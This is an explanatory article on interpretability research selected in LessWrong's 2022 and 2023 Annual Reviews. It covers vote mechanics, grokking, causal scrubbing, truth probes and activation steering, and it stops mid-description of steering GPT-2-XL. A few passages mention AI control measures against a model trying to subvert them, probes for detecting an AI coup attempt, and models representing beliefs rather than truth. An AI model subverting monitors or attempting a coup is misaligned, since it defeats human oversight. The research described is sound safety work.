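# Interpretability research in the LessWrong 2022 and 2023 Annual Reviews

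## How the two votes worked and which interpretability posts they selected

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Researchers use it to publish much of their work on AI alignment, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, founded the site in 2009. It relaunched in late 2017 with a full-time team, which became the organisation Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, according to the *LessWrong* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

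LessWrong holds an Annual Review each winter, in which members review posts that are at least a year old and vote on which have kept their value. The site calls this "kind of like our site's peer review process", and the delay is meant to give early enthusiasm time to fade and flaws time to surface. The 50 posts with the highest vote totals enter a permanent collection called the Best of LessWrong. The 2022 Review, the fifth, covered posts from 2022 and ended with a vote in January 2024. The 2023 Review followed a year later.

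Both rounds included research on interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Seven of the 100 selected posts are clearly about interpretability, and an eighth is borderline. Two well-known papers from the AI company Anthropic, *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, reached the final votes but missed the top 50.

### Interpretability in brief

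A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Its developers can look up every number in it and still not know how it gets from a question to an answer. Its activations are the numbers it computes at some internal point while processing one input.

Most of the interpretability posts in the two Reviews concern transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Each layer takes this vector as input, adds its output to it, and passes the sum to the next layer. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream.

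A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French. Networks often represent a feature as a direction in the space of activations. The further an activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation. LessWrong's topic page *Interpretability (ML & AI)* gives the search for circuits in transformers as an example of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field in which researchers try to reverse-engineer the algorithm a network has learned. In other branches, researchers trace an output back to part of an input, such as the pixels that led a vision model to answer "horse".

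### From nomination to final vote

Oliver Habryka of the LessWrong team described the first of the two rounds in *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (2023). The round began with two weeks of preliminary voting in December 2023. Any member whose account predated 2022 could vote on any post from 2022. A post advanced if it received at least two votes, positive or negative.

Work first published elsewhere was eligible if someone had cross-posted it. A researcher who had worked on one of the later winners asked whether such work was eligible and was told that it was. His example was *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he called one of the best papers of the year. Ineligibility therefore does not explain why the paper later missed the top 50.

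The review phase came next and lasted four weeks. A review is a comment that assesses whether a post's claims are accurate, what it changed in the reader's thinking or work, and what follow-up it calls for. The organisers encouraged authors to review their own posts, and several interpretability posts received self-reviews. Posts with at least one review went on to the final vote, and the rest dropped out, however popular they had been.

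Two years later, a commenter on the announcement of the 2024 Review and its section *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025) pointed out that, under this rule, even a negative first review gets a post into the vote. A member who thinks a post undeserving therefore does better not to review it, or to wait until someone who likes it has written a review.

In the final vote, each member could give a post 1 ("good"), 4 ("important") or 9 ("extremely important"), or the negative of any of these. A vote of strength *n* used *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points, so a 1 used 1 point, a 4 used 10 and a 9 used 45. Each voter had 500 points, enough for eleven 9s or fifty 4s, and the system scaled down all the votes of anyone who went over. An interpretability specialist could back all of the year's leading interpretability posts at full strength, but would have few points left for other posts.

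The 2023 Review kept the three phases, the number of points each vote used and the total each voter received. Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, announced the Review and a few changes to it in *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (2024). A post now needed two positive preliminary votes. Members could use a new tool to import papers and blog posts from other sites because, as he noted, much AI safety research appears outside LessWrong. Reviews with at least 10 karma (the site's score of upvotes minus downvotes) would from then on appear beside the winning posts, so that readers of a post would also see well-received criticism of it. Arnold wrote that the list of winners was only about half the point for him. He also wanted the vote to give members a reason to argue about how the year's ideas fit together. The team treats the vote totals as a strong indicator of what to include in the collection,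 but reserves some right to use its editorial judgement.

### Voters and weights

| | 2022 Review | 2023 Review |
|---|---|---|
| Posts published in the year | 5,330 | 6,264 |
| Posts nominated | 579 | 662 |
| Posts in the final vote | 168 | 209 |
| Reviewing | 227 reviews | 100 reviewers |
| Voters | 333 | 408 |

The first column comes from Ben Pace's *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024) and the second from Arnold's *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025). The two pages count posts slightly differently. Of the 168 posts in the 2022 Review vote, 161 ended with a positive total, and the published ranking omits the other seven. For the 2023 Review, Arnold reports that 209 posts had at least one review and a positive total, but the ranking on the same page has 214 entries.

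Participation grew from 59 voters in the first Review to 333 in the 2022 Review and 408 in the 2023 Review, but the number of votes per post was still small. The 2022 voters cast 5,007 votes, or about 30 per post. In the 2023 Review, only 161 people cast at least the six votes the organisers had asked for, so about three in five voters judged five posts or fewer.

Votes also carried unequal weight. Members earn karma when others upvote their posts and comments, and through the 2022 Review, votes from users with at least 1,000 karma counted three times. In 2022, those users were 121 of the 333 voters and cast 2,801 of the 5,007 votes. If their votes were on average as strong as everyone else's, tripling gave them close to four fifths of the total weight, so the 2022 ranking mostly reflects their judgement.

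Arnold disliked the sudden jump at 1,000 karma, which he thought gave too much power to people who had just passed it and too little to those who had shown good judgement over many years. He also considered karma a messy indicator and did not want to give too much power to the members with the most. For the 2023 Review he multiplied each vote by the member's Strong Vote power. LessWrong members can cast an ordinary or a strong vote on any post. The size of the strong vote rises with karma, and each step takes roughly twice as much karma as the last. Active users soon reach a multiplier of about 6, most long-standing ones have 8 or 9, and a few have 14.

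The sharp jump in vote weight disappeared, but the gap between a newcomer's weight and a veteran's grew to more than three to one. The results page shows votes before multiplication to protect voters' anonymity, so outsiders cannot recompute the totals. The two years used different rules, so small differences in rank between them mean little.

### The selected posts

The results pages number their lists from 0, but the places below count from 1, so the post numbered 33 is 34th here.

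| Review | Place | Post | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking | the algorithm a small network learned for modular addition |
| 2022 | 34 | Causal Scrubbing | a test of whether a proposed explanation of a network is right |
| 2022 | 40 | How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search | a proposal to point an AI's internal search process at a chosen goal |
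| 2022 | 50 | Companion post to the paper "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" | reading from activations whether a statement is true |
| 2023 | 18 | Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector | changing a language model's output by adding a vector to its activations |
| 2023 | 19 | SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation) | tokens that make language models behave strangely |
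| 2023 | 26 | Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability | the case that interpretability will do little for safety |
| 2023 | 42 | Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick (borderline) | singular learning theory, a mathematical account of why networks generalise |

In the 2022 Review, no interpretability post placed higher than 31st, and Collin Burns's post on latent knowledge placed 50th. Most of the top places went to arguments about whether AI will kill everyone and what to do about it, and Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* won. In the 2023 Review, three of the interpretability posts finished in the top 26. The winner was *AI Control*, on safety measures meant to hold even if a model is trying to subvert them.

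Some of these posts report experiments and others only argue. *Just Retarget The Search* is a proposal, and the post in 26th place attacks the field, but both count because interpretability is their subject. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, by Jesse Hoogland, is borderline. It explains why trained networks cope with inputs they have never seen, which is a question about learning in general, and it does not examine the internals of a particular network. It is connected to interpretability through a research programme that builds on the same theory.

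The table omits *Natural Abstractions: Key claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, which came 14th in the 2023 Review, and *Natural Latents: The Math*, which came 17th, although interpretability researchers read both with interest. Both posts are about a theory by John Wentworth, who also wrote *Just Retarget The Search*. According to the theory, very different minds will arrive at the same high-level concepts because the world lends itself to certain summaries of its details. If that is true, people should recognise most of the concepts inside a neural network, which makes interpretability easier. The posts are not in the table because they cover the theory's assumptions and mathematics, and neither explains a network's behaviour by its internals.

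### The posts that missed

| Review | Place | Post | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 67 | Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders (interim report) | a small second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features |
| 2022 | 73 | Toy Models of Superposition | how networks store more features than they have dimensions |
| 2022 | 82 | Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small | experience from tracing one circuit in a language model |
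| 2022 | 112 | A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability | ways in which the field might reduce risk from AI |
| 2023 | 53 | Towards Developmental Interpretability | studying how structure forms in a network during training |
| 2023 | 64 | Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search | why the method behind Burns's post works |
| 2023 | 74 | Towards Monosemanticity | sparse autoencoders on a small language model |
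| 2023 | 168 | Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering | steering applied to flattery and falsehood |

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* missed the cutoff by three places. With a few hundred voters, most of whom rated a handful of posts, that gap is too small to support a judgement about quality. The same is true of the margin by which Burns's post made the cutoff. *Towards Monosemanticity* missed by more, ranking 48 places behind the post that argued against interpretability research as a whole.

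Other interpretability posts ranked lower in both Reviews. In the 2022 Review, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* came 75th and *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* came 115th. In the 2023 Review, a post on using probes (simple classifiers trained on an AI's activations) to detect a coup attempt by the AI came 84th. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which used probes to look for individual neurons that respond to a given feature, came 197th.

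### Karma against votes

Readers had already rated all these posts through karma, which a post starts to collect in its first hours. Karma and vote results often differ. The table compares the karma shown in LessWrong's archive of 2023 posts with the result of the vote. The karma figures are approximate because they were recorded after the vote, and members can still upvote old posts.

| Post (2023) | Karma | Rank by karma | Place in the Review |
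|---|---|---|---|
| SolidGoldMagikarp | 675 | 1 | 19 |
| Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector | 441 | 9 | 18 |
| Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network | 335 | 27 | not in the vote |
| Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability | 334 | 28 | 26 |
| Towards Monosemanticity | 289 | 45 | 74 |

*SolidGoldMagikarp* has more karma than any other post of its year, but it finished one place behind the steering post in the Review, which has about 230 fewer points. The winner, *AI Control*, is not among the 50 posts with the most karma. A commenter on the 2024 announcement suggested using the difference between karma and Review results to find posts that were popular but not endorsed. This is reasonable for posts that reached the final vote, but not for the others. For example, the maze post, which studies the inside of a small maze-solving network, has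 almost the same karma as the sceptical post, but nobody reviewed it, so voters never had the chance to endorse or reject it.

Some 2022 posts show the opposite gap, placing higher in the vote than their karma would suggest. In LessWrong's topic listing, the grokking post has 375 karma and the interim report on sparse autoencoders has 155, and the grokking post also placed higher in the vote. The cross-post of *Toy Models of Superposition* has only 69 karma in LessWrong's archive for September 2022, but it finished six places behind the interim report. One likely reason is that the LessWrong version was a short text with a link to the paper on another site. People who read and admired the paper there had no occasion to upvote the cross-post.

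A high rank means that members still found a post valuable a year or two later, not that they had checked its results. In his announcement of the 2024 Review, the moderator RobertM wrote that LessWrong members can replicate machine-learning experiments relatively easily, but that it is unclear how much people can learn from such experiments about the questions behind them, such as whether and how AI will turn out to be lethal.

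Interpretability took fewer places in the 2024 Review. RobertM's *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026) reports 363 voters and 196 posts in the final vote, with votes again weighted by Strong Vote power. Of the 50 winners on LessWrong's Best of page, one is clearly about a network's internals, Adam Shai's *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). Posts on gradient routing and singular learning theory are borderline cases, and no winner is about sparse autoencoders.

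## Reverse-engineering a small network and testing the explanation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability assume that they can read an algorithm out of a trained network and tell whether they have read it correctly. Two posts selected in the 2022 Review address these assumptions. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, by Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum, explains one very small network in detail. *Causal Scrubbing*, by a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out a general test for such explanations.

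### A network that learned to add on a circle

A network can get every training example right by memorising the answers, but it then fails on examples it has not seen. Researchers at OpenAI found that when they kept training some small networks on the same data long after this point, accuracy on unseen examples jumped from poor to nearly perfect. This late, sudden generalisation is known as grokking.

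Nanda and Lieberum studied grokking in addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 = 120, which leaves 7. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs, using a penalty on large weights called weight decay, and tested it on the rest. Lieberum reproduced grokking in a one-layer network and noticed that its activations rose and fell in regular waves. Nanda, who had recently left Anthropic, then worked out the algorithm and later expanded the post into a conference paper, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The paper reports that the network soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but generalised only after about 10,000 passes through them.

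The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. Take a whole number *k* and let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The number *a* then sits at angle *wa*. Adding 113 to *a* turns the angle through exactly *k* full circles, back to where it started, so the network never has to compute a remainder. For one value of *k*, the calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding, a table that gives each input token its starting vector, supplies cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). This is easy, because a table can hold any function of 113 inputs.
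2. The later parts of the layer multiply these values and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
 sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. The output weights give each candidate answer *c* a score proportional to
 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

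The second step is the hard one because a transformer mostly computes weighted sums and has few ways to multiply two inputs. This network multiplies using attention, which moves information between token positions, and its ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The third step needs only a weighted sum, because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants for each *c*.

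The score has its maximum, 1, when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113. With *a* = 100, *b* = 20 and *k* = 14, the correct answer 7 scores 1 and its neighbour 8 scores about 0.71. But 15 scores 0.998, because eight steps at this frequency make almost exactly one full turn. A single frequency therefore barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. Adding up the scores for several frequencies widens the gap, and the network does this with five, *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 7 would score 5 and 15 only about 1.4.

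Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with that sum, the error on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so what the formula leaves out seems to be noise. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

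### What happened during training

Knowing the algorithm, the researchers could look for it earlier in training, when the network still failed on unseen pairs. They measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. Both measures changed smoothly long before test accuracy jumped. They divided training into three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs. It then builds the circular algorithm while still relying on memory. Finally, weight decay removes the memorised answers, which are no longer needed and require large weights. Accuracy jumps in this last phase, after the network has learned the general method. This rules out the idea that training moves at random among memorising solutions until it finds a general one by chance.

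Nanda is more tentative about why memorisation comes first. He suggests that the parts of the circular algorithm are useful only together, so early in training there is little pressure to improve any one of them, while memorising doesn't require this coordination. He also produced grokking in other small tasks, including five-digit addition with 700 training examples, by limiting the data and adding weight decay. With much more data the networks generalised without a long delay, and with very little they only memorised.

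Hoogland's *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, from the 2023 Review, explains generalisation using singular learning theory, which was developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. Each setting of the parameters gives a different function in a classical statistical model, but in a neural network many settings give the same function, and some functions can arise in far more ways than others. The theory describes an idealised learner that, given *n* examples, favours solutions with a low value of *n* × loss + λ log *n*. Here λ measures a solution's effective complexity, which is half the number of parameters in a classical model and can be much smaller in a network. Of two solutions that fit the data equally well, the learner favours the one with the smaller λ, and on Hoogland's account this is why a network with a huge number of weights can still find a simple rule.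 Watanabe's standard theorems do not apply without further work to ReLU networks, such as the one Nanda studied. The theorems assume that a model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, in a strict mathematical sense, and a ReLU neuron has a kink at zero.

### Nanda's review, and how language models add

Nanda reviewed his own post for the 2022 Review and said he was proud of it but thought people overrated it. He saw its main value as proving that mechanistic interpretability is possible, by recovering a nontrivial and unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He also thought it had helped the field grow. The paper had more than 100 citations in under a year, though he noted that many papers cited it only to show that the field exists. At least one of the researchers he mentored had entered the field because of it. Even so, he thought it plausible that alignment researchers should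 put somewhat less of their effort into mechanistic interpretability.

He gave several reasons for calling the work overrated. His techniques suited modular addition but were of little use on real models. Grokking is fragile and disappears with slightly more or less data. Readers also underestimated how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model. He considered further work on small algorithmic tasks largely exhausted and had moved to language models himself, but he still hoped the algorithm would be relevant to how language models add.

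Later work has largely supported this. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add two numbers below 100. It found that the models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add, the models combine the helices of *a* and *b* into the helix of *a* + *b*, using a version of the rotation method that Nanda had found. The paper tested the helix by activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. On prompts with the first number changed, restoring that number's original activation raised the score of the original answer by 8.34 on average. Restoring only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, and restoring a standard statistical summary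 of the activation with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the statistical summary, so it is not a complete account of how these models represent numbers.

Language models do not simply run the modular algorithm, though. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, one of the same three models, questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10, and only then converts 14 to February. It represents months in a circle but does not rotate around that circle as Nanda's network does. The same 28 neurons in one layer do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The model was also surprisingly bad at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 and 24.

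Other results suggest that models do not all do arithmetic the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Zhong and colleagues found a different algorithm, called the Pizza, in some small networks trained on modular addition, and that Nikankin and colleagues attribute language models' arithmetic to a collection of rules of thumb. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites evidence that some models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), whether a model trained on addition from scratch develops the wave structure depends on how its tokenizer splits numbers. Nanda's algorithm gave researchers the right thing to look for in language models, but they still had to work out how each model used it.

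### Causal scrubbing

Nanda could test his account thoroughly because it came down to a few formulas. For most networks, researchers devised their own tests case by case, usually by disabling a part and checking whether performance fell. Such a test can show that a part matters, but not what information it carries. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, proposed a procedure that tests both and gives one score to the whole explanation:

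1. Researchers draw the hypothesis as a graph. Each node stands for a quantity that the network supposedly computes, and they match it to a part of the network.
2. They choose an input and work back from the output. Where the hypothesis assigns a meaning to an activation, they replace it with the activation from a random input for which that meaning has the same value.
3. Where the hypothesis treats an activation as irrelevant, they replace it with the activation from any random input.
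4. They make all these replacements at once, repeat the process over many inputs, and measure how much of the network's performance survives.

One of their examples is a network that receives three numbers and should output yes if either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results, while the third number and part C play no role. Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7). The researchers may replace A's activation with the one it has on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both cases. They may take B's activation from (1, 9, 2), since 6 and 9 are both above 3, and C's from any input. If the hypothesis is right, D still receives two positive results and the network still outputs yes. If A instead responds to the second number, the swap gives D the wrong result, and the network's outputs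 become less accurate over many inputs.

The replacements come from real inputs because setting an activation to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. The network might then do worse because of the unusual state rather than the lost information. The score is the percentage of loss recovered, where loss is the network's error. A score of 100% means the scrubbed network does as well as the original, and 0% means it does no better than a baseline without that information.

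The team first applied the method to a three-layer transformer that judges whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced, with 99.99% accuracy on random strings. They had already studied the network and believed it checked whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and whether the opening ones ever outnumber the closing ones when the string is read from the right. A hypothesis that assigned these two checks to three attention heads recovered 88% of the loss. The score rose to 93% when the team added that two of the heads also check whether the first parenthesis is an opening one. It fell to 72% when they also specified how the heads get their information, so the broad account was good but the detailed one missed part of what the network does.

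Induction heads did worse. These attention heads help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Dursley" has appeared in a text as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", then at the next "urs" the head looks back to "ley" and raises its probability. In the standard account, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head searches for a token marked "urs". The team tested this in a two-layer language model, where 0% meant feeding the induction heads an unrelated text. Tested separately, the three parts of the account recovered between 51% and 90% of the loss. Together they recovered 35%. The team then revised the hypothesis step by step:

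| What the hypothesis includes | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Input from all first-layer heads, ignoring how their attention varies with the text | 62% |
| Information from the last three tokens, not only the last one or two | 76% |
| Unrestricted input from the heads that find the previous token or copies of the current one | 91% |
| As in the 76% version, but with the copy-finding heads treated as if they always looked at the current token | 86% |

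The 91% version scores highest but explains less than the 86% version, because it doesn't specify how several heads behave. A researcher can always raise the score by claiming less, so the percentage means little unless the hypothesis is reported with it.

### False explanations that pass

A high score does not prove a hypothesis true. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small artificial programs whose workings are known. One experiment compares 24 hypotheses about the order in which a program adds four digits, and the scores match how wrong each hypothesis is. But the paper also reports false hypotheses that recover 100% of the loss.

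In one case, a program sums a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2. The last number is always 1 or −1. A false hypothesis treats it as irrelevant, so scrubbing replaces it at random. Half the time the replacement is the same number and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time it cancels the program's mistake and the error is 0, and in the remaining quarter the error is 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. "Causal Scrubbing" describes such cancellation as likely mainly when a network performs poorly, because swaps can then improve some answers while damaging others. It recommends checking the loss on individual examples, which clearly shows the cancellation in this case.

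Chan and colleagues had run into a related problem with the parenthesis checker. When they made one hypothesis more specific, its score rose from 77% to 84%, although a more specific hypothesis should be harder to satisfy. They did not accept the improvement as genuine, because the extra random replacements had averaged out a signal that the hypothesis failed to explain. They proposed letting a critic add details to a hypothesis to see whether the score changed, but they had not worked out how to combine two hypotheses that divide up the network differently.

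Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, argued in a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* that a scrubbing test checks a prediction of the hypothesis, and false hypotheses can make true predictions. He gave failed tests more weight, because the swaps that a true hypothesis permits should not hurt performance. On this view, the method is better at rejecting explanations than at confirming them, and the 35% result is stronger evidence against the induction-heads explanation than the 93% result is for the parentheses explanation.

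### The verdict in the 2022 Review

Some months after publication, Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew what the percentages meant. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct, but when the score was much lower, he could not tell whether the explanation was mostly right with some details missing or too incomplete to be useful for alignment.

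In his self-review he still called the metric by far the most reasonable one available. He thought the work's main contribution was its negative results, which showed that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people had described. Redwood abandoned interpretability a few months later, partly because of these results, and he was glad it did. He thought the results had little influence on anyone else. The method was tedious to implement, it made researchers' explanations look bad, and the field gave little attention to checking whether its explanations were faithful. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and wished Redwood had never tried.

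One person who replied to the review agreed with much of this but listed several uses of the method. They had applied causal scrubbing to the modular arithmetic results, which held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles set by Stephen Casper, and Erik Jenner was still pursuing a closely related research agenda. These examples show the method had some influence, but the successes all involve small or toy models, so they do not contradict Shlegeris's view of larger ones.

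### Testing explanations in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still test explanations by swapping activations between inputs, but often one variable at a time. Feucht and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to find a small part of the model's activations that appeared to hold one variable, such as the starting month. They then copied that part from one question into another. If that part holds the starting month, copying it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. At the right layer, swaps isolated the starting month and the number of months to add with more than 95% accuracy. In another test, they copied the result of a month question into an ordinary sum. The model never answered with a month, and in over 60% of cases it gave the predicted number, such as 14 for six months after August, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct.

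They also used directions found on ordinary sums to steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. This is a demanding test because those tasks played no part in finding the directions. The steering worked only after they strengthened the signal tenfold, which they took as a sign that these directions alone may not fully override the model's later processing.

Tests like these show clearly where a model holds a particular quantity and whether later layers use it. Unlike causal scrubbing, they do not test every part of an explanation together. That can make a large difference, as in the induction results, where each part recovered at least half the loss but the whole recovered about a third. The field has not agreed on a standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, cites recent calls for claims that others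 can falsify and reproduce, and proposes a common framework for evaluating such claims along five dimensions.

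## Reading and steering a model's internal concepts, and the tokens it never learned

Researchers may be able to use a network's internals without understanding its full algorithm, by finding where it represents one concept and then reading or changing that part. John Wentworth's *Just Retarget The Search*, selected in the 2022 Review, bases an alignment plan on this idea.

### Pointing a search at a chosen goal

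The plan assumes that a trained AI contains a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal as input and looks for a way to achieve it. Wentworth expects capable systems to have one because they must pursue many different subgoals, and one reusable search can serve them all. The plan also assumes that the AI has an internal concept that matches something people would want it to aim for, such as human values or what its user intends. Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions gives him a reason to expect this.

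If both assumptions hold, researchers can find the search process and the concept, then make the concept the goal of the search. They don't need to define human values or design a reward that captures them, because the AI has already learned the concept.

Either assumption could be false. Alex Turner, who led the work on steering described below, favours shard theory, in which a trained agent has many goals that different situations activate. Such a network has no single goal for researchers to overwrite. The concept also has to be very accurate. A concept that is accurate in ordinary situations may be wrong in strange ones, and a powerful search covers many strange plans. It could select a plan that scores highly only because of an error in the concept.

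Turner and his colleagues achieved a small version of retargeting in a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards cheese. They found a channel, one component of the network's activations, that tracked the cheese's location. When they set a single activation in that channel to +5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze. They had changed the representation of a target without identifying a search process, and they wrote that they still mostly did not understand the circuits involved. A location in a maze is also much easier to pick out than a concept such as the user's intent.

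### Looking for truth without labels

Collin Burns's post is about reading one concept, truth. People can train a model to answer correctly as long as they can check its answers. Burns was concerned with later models that know things their trainers do not, which might learn to say what people believe instead. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for truth inside the model without telling it which answers were right. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has three steps:

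1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. For example, *x*⁺ is "Is Paris in France? Yes" and *x*⁻ is "Is Paris in France? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations. Subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" text and the average "no" activation from every "no" text, so that the difference between the two words does not dominate.
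3. Train a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability *p* that the text is true.

The training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term rewards consistency, so if "yes" has probability 0.9, "no" should have 0.1. A probe could satisfy this term by giving 0.5 to every answer, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the lower of the two probabilities towards zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

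Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was on average 4% more accurate than asking the model directly. It could also find correct answers when the prompt was misleading.

However, the loss does not determine whether a high output means true or false. A probe that gives 0.1 to every true text and 0.9 to every false one has the same loss as a probe with those values swapped. Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways on the test data and kept the higher accuracy. This choice uses labels, and it means a probe can never score below 50%.

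### The review of Burns's post

Lawrence Chan, first author on "Causal Scrubbing", wrote the long review of the paper and the post (listed on his profile page, *All of LawrenceC's Comments + Replies*). He wrote it because nobody else had reviewed the post, and without a review it might have missed the final vote.

Chan had expected CCS to fail, and its success made him more willing to try simple methods first. He rated the post highly, though not at the maximum. He praised its discussion of limitations as more careful than the paper's and credited Burns with testing an idea that others had doubted. But he thought the paper overstated its results, and in hindsight he did not think basic CCS was a promising way to extract knowledge from language models. The probe often found a prominent feature other than truth. He also objected to using the test data to decide which end of the probe meant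 "true". A fairer comparison lowered the headline numbers significantly, though he believed, relying on other people's checks, that the results generally held up.

One commenter said that many people had dramatically overrated the results, partly because they misunderstood why the method worked. Another suggested that CCS had spread widely because it gave truth a mathematical form, which appealed to a community devoted to rationality. A third said they wouldn't call it interpretability, because you can train a probe to separate true from false without learning how the model works.

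### Why the probe worked

In *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, Scott Emmons argued that CCS succeeded mostly because of its contrast pairs, though readers had credited its loss. He cited a comparison in the original paper with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the direction along which data vary most. PCA did about as well as CCS when applied to the differences between the two activations in each pair, although it does not enforce logical consistency.

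The two texts in a pair are nearly identical, so subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what the model represents about the question. Subtracting the averages removes the general difference between "yes" and "no". Whether "yes" is the right answer is one of the few things that still varies from pair to pair, and on simple datasets it is often the largest source of variation.

One reviewer of Emmons's post had seen "some mystique" in the CCS loss. They had hoped researchers could find a concept in a network by writing down its properties, such as the consistency of truth. Emmons's post lowered their enthusiasm for CCS more than any other post did. They thought that only a lazy version of the broader idea of simple internal concepts had been refuted.

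Researchers at Google DeepMind made the stronger objection that properties other than truth can also satisfy the consistency requirement. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe would have zero loss if it gave *x*⁺ a probability of 1 and *x*⁻ a probability of 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not. This is because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and are fully confident. A linear probe cannot represent every such property, but the loss does not favor truth over the others it can represent.

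The same researchers showed the problem with film reviews. They added either "Alice thinks it's positive" or "Alice thinks it's negative" at random to each review, then built contrast pairs about whether the review was positive. The unsupervised methods found Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This bears directly on Burns's worry about advanced models, because CCS may find what people believe instead of what is true if a model represents people's beliefs more prominently.

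Schouten and Bloem (2025) clarified the method by rewriting CCS as an eigenproblem, a standard type of matrix problem that PCA also solves. Their version can be solved exactly, without training a probe from a random starting point, and it performs about as well as the original. It also gives each direction an interpretable score, but a direction with a good score can still represent Alice's opinion.

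### Steering GPT-2-XL

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Turner and his colleagues tested for use by changing the activations and watching the output. Their post *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* describes activation addition, a method that needs no training. To make GPT-2-XL's replies more loving, they did the following:

1. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate" and recorded the residual stream just before layer 6 of 48.
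2. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first and multiplied the result by 5.
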